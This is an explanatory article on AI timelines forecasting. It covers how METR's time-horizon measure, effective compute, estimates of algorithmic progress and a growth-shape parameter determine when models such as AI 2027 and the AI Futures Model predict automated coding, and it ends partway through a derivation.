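# Growth curves and effective compute in AI forecasting: how the choice of curve sets the date

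## What these forecasts predict and how to read a logarithmic trend

AI timelines forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do all the programming at an AI company. One common method takes a measure of ability that has grown steadily for some years, extends its trend, and reads off the date at which the trend reaches a chosen level. That date depends, sometimes very heavily, on the shape of the curve that the forecaster extends. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in December 2025, has a parameter that sets whether each doubling of ability is easier than the one before it, equally hard, or harder. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, noted in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that this parameter could move the arrival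 of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

It is odd that one of the model's 33 parameters should matter this much. Kwa suspects that the model's underlying measure of ability, METR's "time horizon", is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value. His criticism carries some weight because he is a lead author of the paper that introduced the time horizon. The scale on which forecasters draw these trends helps explain how the problem arises.

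### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than the equal amounts they represent on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Each of these steps is one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A doubling is about 0.30 OOMs, the base-10 logarithm of 2, so it takes about 3.3 doublings to make one OOM.

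Suppose that an AI can handle one-hour tasks today and that this length doubles every six months. It will handle two-hour tasks after 6 months, four-hour tasks after 12, eight-hour tasks after 18 and sixteen-hour tasks after 24. On an ordinary graph this is a curve that gets steeper and steeper, since the first doubling adds one hour and the fourth adds eight. On a logarithmic axis every doubling climbs the same 0.30 of an order of magnitude in the same six months, and the points fall on a straight line. In symbols, if *h*₀ is the starting length and *d* the doubling time, the length after time *t* is

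*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), and so log₁₀ *h*(*t*) = log₁₀ *h*₀ + 0.301 × *t*/*d*.

The second expression describes a straight line with slope 0.301/*d*. A straight line on a logarithmic axis therefore means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends, the doubling time is changing. In the table, the four doublings stay the same and only the time each one takes varies.

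| Task length reached | Doublings take 6, 6, 6, 6 months | Doublings take 6, 5, 4, 3 months | Doublings take 6, 7, 8, 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 hours | month 12 | month 11 | month 13 |
| 8 hours | month 18 | month 15 | month 21 |
| 16 hours | month 24 | month 18 | month 30 |
| Line on a logarithmic axis | straight | bends upward | bends downward |
| Name of the growth | exponential | superexponential | subexponential |

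After two doublings the fastest and slowest columns are only two months apart, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference. After four doublings they are a year apart. These forecasts extend the trend over ten doublings or more, so curves that look nearly the same in the data can reach the threshold many years apart.

Which of the three names applies also depends on the horizontal axis. METR plots its measure against the release dates of AI systems. The AI Futures Model plots it against effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A trend can be straight on one of these axes and curved on the other, because effective compute need not grow at a constant rate. A claim that growth is "superexponential" is therefore incomplete unless the axis is specified.

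### METR's time horizon

The vertical axis usually shows the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the AI has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

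METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on a collection of tasks. The first collection had 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies thirtyfold. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the AI takes doesn't affect the result.

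For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its success rate against the logarithm of task length:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and the fit gives *h* and *β* for each AI. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8 on the same curve.

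The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, an AI with a 50% horizon of two hours has about a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 77% for a half-hour task, and 80% for a task of around 24 minutes. In general, raising the odds of success from even to four to one requires halving the task length ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, times, which shortens the task by a factor of about five. This is consistent with the fitted results of Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

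Some of the gap may come from measurement error. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) expected errors in the human times to lower 80% horizons in general. For example, a hard task labeled with too short a time could add failures among the tasks that count as short. Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The same formula would put the 99% horizon some 200 times below the 50% one, at well under a minute for the AI in the example, but METR does not report that figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

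The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on some of METR's internal coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code.

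Equal steps on the logarithmic axis are equal ratios of human time, but they need not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data by letting difficulty rise with human time in whatever pattern fitted best. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whether doublings are getting easier therefore depends partly on AI and partly on the tasks METR happened to collect.

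### Two models and their milestones

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the timelines model published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing people at every cognitive task within about a year. The paper also includes estimates from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. The model estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder (SC) internally. This means that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run. Lifland and Jurkovic chose coding because they expect a superhuman coder to speed up AI research substantially. The simpler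 of their two methods extends the time-horizon trend. The other starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and adds an estimated delay for each remaining gap, such as working in very large codebases or without ready-made tests.

The AI Futures Model is the AI Futures Project's replacement for it, and Lifland worked on both. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The definition uses a thought experiment in which the AI joins the present-day project, gets 5% of the computing supply, and replaces every human coder. The AI qualifies if work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. An AC only has to match the existing staff, while a superhuman coder has to outdo it many times over, so dates for the two milestones are not interchangeable.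 The newer model also accounts for growth in compute and researchers slowing down or speeding up, and it continues past the AC to AI that chooses research directions well and eventually to superintelligence.

Both models use the same method, which Lifland describes in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The forecaster predicts how the time horizon will change, then decides what horizon would be enough to fully automate coding. The forecast date is when the predicted horizon reaches that level. Critics say the AI Futures Project relies too much on straight lines, and the group replies in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start.

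METR's own extrapolation uses the simplest form of the method. Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. The best system they had measured at the time had a horizon of 110 minutes, about six and a half doublings short of the threshold. At roughly seven months per doubling, their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029.

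The AI 2027 model starts from a shorter horizon and sets a higher threshold. It uses the 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a central doubling time of 4.5 months from March 2025. Jurkovic's central threshold was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours, which is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. A straight line reaches that threshold around the end of 2028. Lifland judged that six months would be enough if the tasks were like real work, but METR's tasks are tidier, so he set the threshold on METR's scale at ten years. That is about 20,000 working hours, a little over 16 doublings away, and the same line reaches it in spring 2031. The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about a month because companies have better systems in-house than they release.

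Yet both forecasters' published medians from this method were 2027. The difference arises because the simulation, unlike the straight line, has AI speeding up the research that improves it, and in many runs the doublings also get shorter. The thresholds lie far beyond the measured range. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people, and in August METR still marked anything above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Some of the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

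Since nobody knows the right threshold or doubling time, both models use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random from the forecaster's stated ranges. The resulting dates form a distribution, whose median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic gave Lifland's threshold an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and his runs produced a median of 2027 with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039. The range of dates reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not the chance that its structure is wrong. Lifland therefore adjusted for what the models omit, which gave his overall forecast a later median of 2030.

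## Effective compute and how it is measured

Effective compute, the horizontal axis of the AI Futures Model, is the product of two factors. Let *C* be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations). Let *S* be software efficiency, the number of times less compute today's methods need than a reference year's methods to reach the same performance. Effective compute is then

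*E* = *C* × *S*.

Suppose a company trains a system with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need 100 times less compute than those of 2020. Its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, because a developer using 2020 methods would have needed that much to match it. The unit is "2020 FLOP", and the figure can't be interpreted without the year.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log₁₀ *E* = log₁₀ *C* + log₁₀ *S*.

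If compute grows tenfold and software efficiency grows a hundredfold, effective compute grows by 1 + 2 = 3 OOMs. A forecaster can therefore estimate the two trends separately and add their slopes. The sum treats an OOM of better software as equivalent to an OOM of extra hardware, which is a strong assumption. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains this assumption with a graph. Capability rises along a line as training compute grows, and better software shifts the whole line to the left. *S* is the size of that shift, which is a single number only if the old and new lines are parallel.

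### From image classifiers to AI timelines

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of newer networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The target was AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% on a standard image test. The best network of 2019 reached it with 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. The result is sensitive to the exact target. AlexNet reached 78.8% about two-thirds of the way through its training, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain from 44x to 30x.

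Hernandez and Brown also pointed out that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which implies a factor of 25 from algorithms.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used effective compute to forecast AI. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and converted the algorithmic progress she expected into an equivalent amount of extra training compute. Her median date for human-level AI was around 2050. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's later assessment that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. She had lowered her estimate of that progress partly because she was concerned that benchmarks overstate it by covering only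 what is easy to measure.

Cotra treated future software progress as an input, whereas Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model calculates it. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of them from AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, so software efficiency and effective compute grow faster. The AI Futures Model keeps this feedback but doesn't use the brain as a benchmark. Instead, it estimates how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon has required and how much the remaining doublings will require.

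Training compute is the easier of the two factors to track. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 4 to 5x a year, using models released up to May 2024. Compute for notable models in general grew 4.1x a year from 2010. For models among the ten largest at their release, growth slowed to 4.2x a year around 2018. Language models grew faster, at 9.5x a year from 2017, but much of that was catching up with the rest of the field, and the largest ones grew about 5x a year after mid-2020. As a check, Epoch started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and extended a 4x trend to March 2023. This gives 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model, compared with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A rate of 4.5x a year, or 0.65 OOMs, is a fair summary of the record to 2024, though growth may not continue at this pace.

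### Estimating software efficiency from a scaling law

Nobody can observe *S* directly. The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. They added a term for the passage of time. In slightly simplified notation:

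*L* = *L*₀ + *A* / *N*ₑ^*α* + *B* / *D*ₑ^*β*

*N*ₑ = *N* × e^(*u*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*ₑ = *D* × e^(*v*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*L* is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next fragment of text. *L*₀ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text, because text is partly unpredictable. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *A* and *B* set how much error comes from limited model size and limited text, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly that error shrinks as *N* and *D* grow. *Y* is the year of publication and *Y*₀ is the reference year.

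The rates *u* and *v* represent software progress. A model with *N* parameters in year *Y* performs as well as a larger model, with *N*ₑ parameters, would have in the reference year. The same applies to the amount of training text. Substituting *N*ₑ into the formula gives (*A* / *N*^*α*) × e^(−*αu*(*Y* − *Y*₀)), so better methods cut this part of the error by a constant percentage each year even if the model stays the same size.

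Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. If physical compute stays fixed while effective parameters grow at rate *u* and effective data at rate *v*, effective compute grows at rate *u* + *v* and doubles every ln 2 / (*u* + *v*) years. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled once a year, effective compute would double every six months and quadruple in a year.

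Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The version they kept, which predicted held-out models well with few parameters, gave a doubling time of 6.1 months. The median across all the versions they considered was 7.5 months. Their headline estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The plausible range is about 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold to 1.5-fold reduction each year.

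The central yearly rate compounds to a factor of 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. This is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data directly shows a gain of even 10,000x. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold, or 4.3 + 6 = 10.3 OOMs.

The fit cannot easily separate the effects of time and scale, because developers adopted better methods and bigger training runs together. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. In an Epoch AI post, a writer who worked on the original estimate concedes that true growth could be as much as nine times slower and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

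### Comparing systems with equal scores

Researchers can also look for systems that perform equally well and compare the compute that went into them. Individual benchmarks make this awkward, because new systems soon score close to 100% and the comparison stops working. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models. They then assumed that a model's capability score *M* depends on its training compute as

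*M* = *k* ln *C* + *b*,

where *k* is the capability gained from more compute and *b* reflects the quality of the software. To find *k*, they used families of Llama models, which Meta trained at different sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and turning this into compute gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

The estimate of software progress depends almost entirely on *k*, which measures how much extra compute improves capability. If *k* is low, more of the observed improvement must come from software. The first Llama generation gave a *k* of 0.18 and software progress of 5x a year. The second gave 0.20 and 4x, and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and put the overall range at 1x to 50x a year. When they tracked the models with the most efficient software instead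 of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each score it considers on a benchmark index, the paper finds the model that reached that score with the least compute at each date from 2023 to 2025, then draws a line through those models. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on an average that gives some score levels more weight. The title rounds the second figure to 60.

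This study measures how quickly followers can reproduce a leader's results with less compute, which the other two studies do not measure. Followers know the goal is reachable and can train on text that the leader's model produced, but neither advantage helps the leader go further. The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also range from about 2x a year at one score level to 30,000x at another. A critic argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, models from Meta and xAI that used a lot of compute for what they could do, were driving the result. Removing both lowered the average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up.

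The result of every equal-score comparison also depends on which score is chosen. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes software look unimportant, since an older model can reach it with a little more compute. Software seems to account for nearly all the progress when the target is hard, because the older model might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

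| Estimate | Software gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Text prediction, initial training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | about 6x | 1x to 50x | Combined benchmark scores of the most capable models |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | about 9x | 3x to 40x | The same scores, for the models with the most efficient software |
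| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 2x to 30,000x between score levels | Cost of catching up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 |

Some other figures cluster near the bottom of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a 3x estimate that other researchers derived from falling prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price of using a model and the compute needed to train it are different quantities.

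For a forecast of what the leading company can do, the 3x figure is probably too low, since it leaves out everything developers do after initial training. The 16x to 60x figures are probably too high, since they include the advantages of following the leader. Epoch AI's post gives a guess of 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x, and adds that the guess might change from day to day.

### How much effective compute one doubling costs

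These differences change how much effective compute a given gain in capability appears to require. The table combines each software estimate in turn with training compute that grows 4.5x a year and a time horizon that doubles three times a year. The time horizon therefore grows 8-fold a year, close to the 7.6-fold growth that Ho, Denain and colleagues found when they translated their capability trend into time horizons.

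| Software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | OOMs per year | Software's share of the OOMs | OOMs per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 13.5x | 1.13 | 42% | 0.38 |
| 6x | 27x | 1.43 | 54% | 0.48 |
| 16x | 72x | 1.86 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 60x | 270x | 2.43 | 73% | 0.81 |

In the second row, effective compute grows by log₁₀ 4.5 + log₁₀ 6 = 0.65 + 0.78 = 1.43 OOMs a year. Dividing by three doublings a year gives 0.48 OOMs per doubling, so each doubling of the horizon takes a tripling of effective compute. In the last row, each doubling takes more than a sixfold increase.

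The four rows describe the same observed progress, but they give the same date only as long as compute and software keep growing at their old rates. Ten more doublings require 3.8 OOMs of effective compute in the first row and 8.1 in the last, but effective compute also grows faster in the last row, so both take three years and four months. A forecaster who uses the first row attributes most of the past growth to hardware, while one who uses the last attributes nearly three-quarters of it to software. They will therefore disagree about what happens if spending on hardware levels off, or if AI begins to speed up software research.

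The software growth rate and the effective compute needed per horizon doubling should come from the same row. Combining 60x software growth with 0.38 OOMs per doubling, for instance, would imply more than six doublings a year, twice the rate used to calculate the OOMs per doubling.

### Was GPT-4 to GPT-5 a step of four OOMs?

In the AI Futures Model, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 4 orders of magnitude, according to a reply one of its developers wrote to a reader. This figure is an output of the model and depends on its estimate of software efficiency. Nobody has trained a GPT-4-style system with 10,000 times the compute to see whether it matches GPT-5.

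About 29 months passed between the two releases, so 4 OOMs works out to 1.66 OOMs a year. If training compute grew at its usual 0.65 OOMs a year, software accounted for the other 1.0, or 10x a year. That matches the best guess in Epoch AI's post and falls between the 6x and 16x rows of the table.

The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues allows another check that doesn't need either model's date or training compute. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 1.05. Dividing this by *k* gives the natural logarithm of the compute increase that would have had the same effect. With the average *k* of 0.168, the increase is about 500-fold, or 2.7 OOMs. With the Llama 2 value of 0.20 it is 2.3 OOMs, and with the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12 it is 3.8. Only the Llama 3.1 value, which the researchers trusted least, gives a result close to 4 OOMs. The claim is possible but at the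 high end, and an error of more than one OOM wouldn't be surprising.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

This arithmetic assumes that better software shifts the line of capability against compute without changing its slope. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of various sizes with old and new methods.

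They began by removing modern improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most saved less than a factor of two in compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total at small scale was less than 100x, far below 22,000x.

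The difference between LSTMs and transformers, compared at different sizes, accounted for most of the missing gain. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target that took more compute. The transformer's line was steeper than the LSTM's, but removing most of the improvements made since 2017 barely changed the transformer's slope.

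Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical training run for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352x gain, and better balancing model size and training text gave another 3.7x. Smaller gains brought the total to 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total, and the gains from both increase with compute.

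*S* therefore depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers, all with the same modern design. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Since the design never changes, the 63% comes entirely from using more compute with a design that benefits more from it than LSTMs do.

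In the example, efficiency (*S*) rises 63% while compute (*C*) grows 4.1-fold, so *S* grows roughly as *C* to the power 0.35 (log 1.63 / log 4.1 = 0.35). Effective compute (*E* = *C* × *S*) then grows roughly as *C* to the power 1.35, and each OOM of hardware adds about 1.35 OOMs of effective compute. Adding log *C* and log *S* still gives the right total, but the two no longer change independently. If compute stops growing, some of the apparent software progress stops too.

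*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 does nothing when *T* is 100 and multiplies capability by ten when *T* is 1,000. Even a sudden leap in algorithms would therefore have its full effect only once there was enough compute. The paper also suggests a less restrictive explanation. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, and if it had stayed flat, they might have found methods that work well at smaller scale.

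The evidence for scale dependence is far from settled. The experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach modern training runs. Epoch's post also quotes a gain of over 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP from the same study, much more than the study's current figures imply, so the exact totals deserve little weight. An appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives evidence against scale dependence, since it reports negligible changes in the exponents of the scaling law when they were allowed to vary over time. However, the paper's data include few old methods at large scale, which are needed to detect a tilt, whereas Gundlach and colleagues varied method and scale separately. Their experiments are better evidence that the lines tilt than of how much they tilt.

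### Better data, reinforcement learning and inference

Some progress comes from sources other than algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are fairly similar in design, but they are almost six years apart, which at 10x a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's post argues that much of the gain probably comes from better training data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written for particular tasks. Such gains fit the definition of effective compute well enough if "software" includes data, but it is less clear whether they carry over to new abilities. If one dataset cuts the compute needed to learn algebra tenfold and another does the same for programming, the two gains don't combine into a hundredfold reduction for either subject.

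Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is harder to account for in effective compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain in software efficiency only if the count excludes the teacher's training compute. Distillation also doesn't raise the highest level of capability, because a developer can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet. This is one reason to be careful with catch-up rates when forecasting the most advanced systems.

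Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts problems and adjusts itself according to whether it succeeds. Developers now rely on it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. There is too little public data on how much compute this stage uses to work out a trend. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling their total training costs, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. If he is right, some of the recent apparent rise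 in software efficiency came from a cheap expansion that developers can't repeat.

Reasoning models also use more compute while answering, which is called inference compute. *C* counts only training compute, so a system that improves by thinking for longer seems to have better software, even though it needs the extra compute for every answer. In the exchange about GPT-4 and GPT-5, the AI Futures author considered how much extra inference compute would make up the 4 OOMs. At conversion rates Ord had proposed, it would take 6 OOMs if the gain came from initial training, or 2 if it came from reinforcement learning.

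The author answered that no single conversion rate works. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levels off at a horizon of around ten minutes however much text it produces, while GPT-5 gets beyond two hours. GPT-4o with more thinking time may therefore be a reasonable substitute for GPT-5 on a ten-minute task, but no practical amount of thinking would make it one on a two-hour task. This is a good reason not to attribute GPT-5's improvement solely to extra inference, but it raises a similar problem for effective compute itself.

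### Abilities that older methods could not reach

Software efficiency at a given level of performance is the compute the old method needs to reach that level divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method levels off below that performance, the ratio is undefined. Hernandez and Brown recognised the limits of their measure early on. They thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. Their measure tracks how little compute a network needs to match AlexNet, so it can't capture capabilities that AlexNet could never reach.

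Forecasters get around this by comparing methods that are close in time, which can usually do some of the same things, and multiplying the gains. They compare methods from 2025 with those from 2024, those from 2024 with those from 2023, and so on back to the reference year. The result is closer to a price index, which links one year's goods to the next because nobody could buy a smartphone in 1950. It no longer means that someone in the reference year could have matched today's systems with enough hardware. The total also depends on how the links are made. Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains overlap, so multiplying them can inflate it.

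An error that builds up along the chain can also change the apparent shape of progress. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year and software really improves 6x a year throughout. If the later links are based on catch-up comparisons that give software growth of 16x a year, the effective compute needed for each doubling seems to rise from 0.48 to 0.62 OOMs. A forecaster would conclude that each doubling was getting harder, when only the measurement method had changed.

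## The growth-shape parameter and the curves it produces

In both the AI 2027 model and the AI Futures Model, a single number, *r*, sets the shape of growth. Each doubling of the time horizon takes *r* times as many months, or OOMs of effective compute, as the doubling before it. If one doubling takes 0.48 OOMs and the next takes 0.43, *r* is about 0.9. Growth is superexponential when *r* is below 1, exponential when it is 1, and subexponential when it is above 1.

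In Lifland and Jurkovic's AI 2027 model, each successive doubling takes 10% less time than the last in a superexponential simulation run (*r* = 0.9) and 10% more in a subexponential run (*r* = 1.1). These small changes compound with each doubling.

### The cost of *n* doublings

Let *T*₀ be the cost of the first doubling. The second then costs *rT*₀, the third *r*²*T*₀, and so on. The total cost of *n* doublings is

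*T*(*n*) = *T*₀ × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n* − 1)).

Multiplying both sides by *r* moves every term in the brackets up by one power:

*r* × *T*(*n*) = *T*₀ × (*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … + *r*^*n*).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything in the brackets except the 1 at the start and the *r*^*n* at the end. This leaves (1 − *r*) × *T*(*n*) = *T*₀ × (1 − *r*^*n*), and so

*T*(*n*) = *T*₀ × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

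When *r* is 1, this expression becomes zero divided by zero, but every doubling then takes *T*₀, so the total is *nT*₀. The number of doublings between a starting horizon *h*₀ and a target *H* is *n* = log₂(*H*/*h*₀). *n* is rarely a whole number, but the formula also works for fractions, giving a smooth curve through the whole-number points.

The AI 2027 model has a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a central value of 4.5 months for the first doubling time. A target of one working month, or 167 hours, is 668 times the starting horizon, so *n*, the number of doublings needed, is about 9.4. With *r* at 0.9, *r*^*n* is 0.372 and the formula gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.372) / 0.1, or about 28 months, which is as long as 6.3 doublings would take at the original rate. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *r* and for Lifland's much higher threshold of ten working years.

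| *r* | Months to one working month (9.4 doublings) | Months to ten working years (16.3 doublings) | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 51 | 90 |
| 1 | 42 | 73 | never |
| 1.05 | 52 | 109 | never |
| 1.1 | 65 | 168 | never |

Counting from March 2025, the second column runs from July 2027 to August 2030, if nothing else speeds up or slows down progress. The third column spans almost eleven years. The further away the target, the more *r* matters, because its effect compounds over more doublings.

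The value of *r* also determines how much the choice of threshold matters. Raising the threshold from one working month to ten working years, a factor of 120, delays the forecast date by 9 months when *r* is 0.9, 31 months when *r* is 1, and eight and a half years when *r* is 1.1. Two forecasters who both use 0.9 can therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred about what it takes to automate coding and still agree on the year.

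Values very close to 1 make little difference over a forecast of this length. Lifland said on AXRP that at 0.99, growth would technically be superexponential but there wouldn't be enough doublings for the effect to build up. At that value, the forecast reaches a horizon of one working month after 40.5 months instead of 42, and a ten-year horizon about 7% sooner than on the straight line.

### The horizon as a function of time

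The AI 2027 code uses *T*(*n*) directly because it only has to calculate the time taken to reach a threshold, so it never draws the whole curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal inverted the formula to show the horizon it gives at each date.

Let *t* be the time since the start. Setting *T*(*n*) equal to *t* and rearranging gives

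*r*^*n* = 1 − (1 − *r*) × *t* / *T*₀.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n*, the number of doublings completed by time *t*. The horizon is *h*₀ × 2^*n*, which works out as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × [1 − (1 − *r*) × *t* / *T*₀]^(ln 2 / ln *r*).

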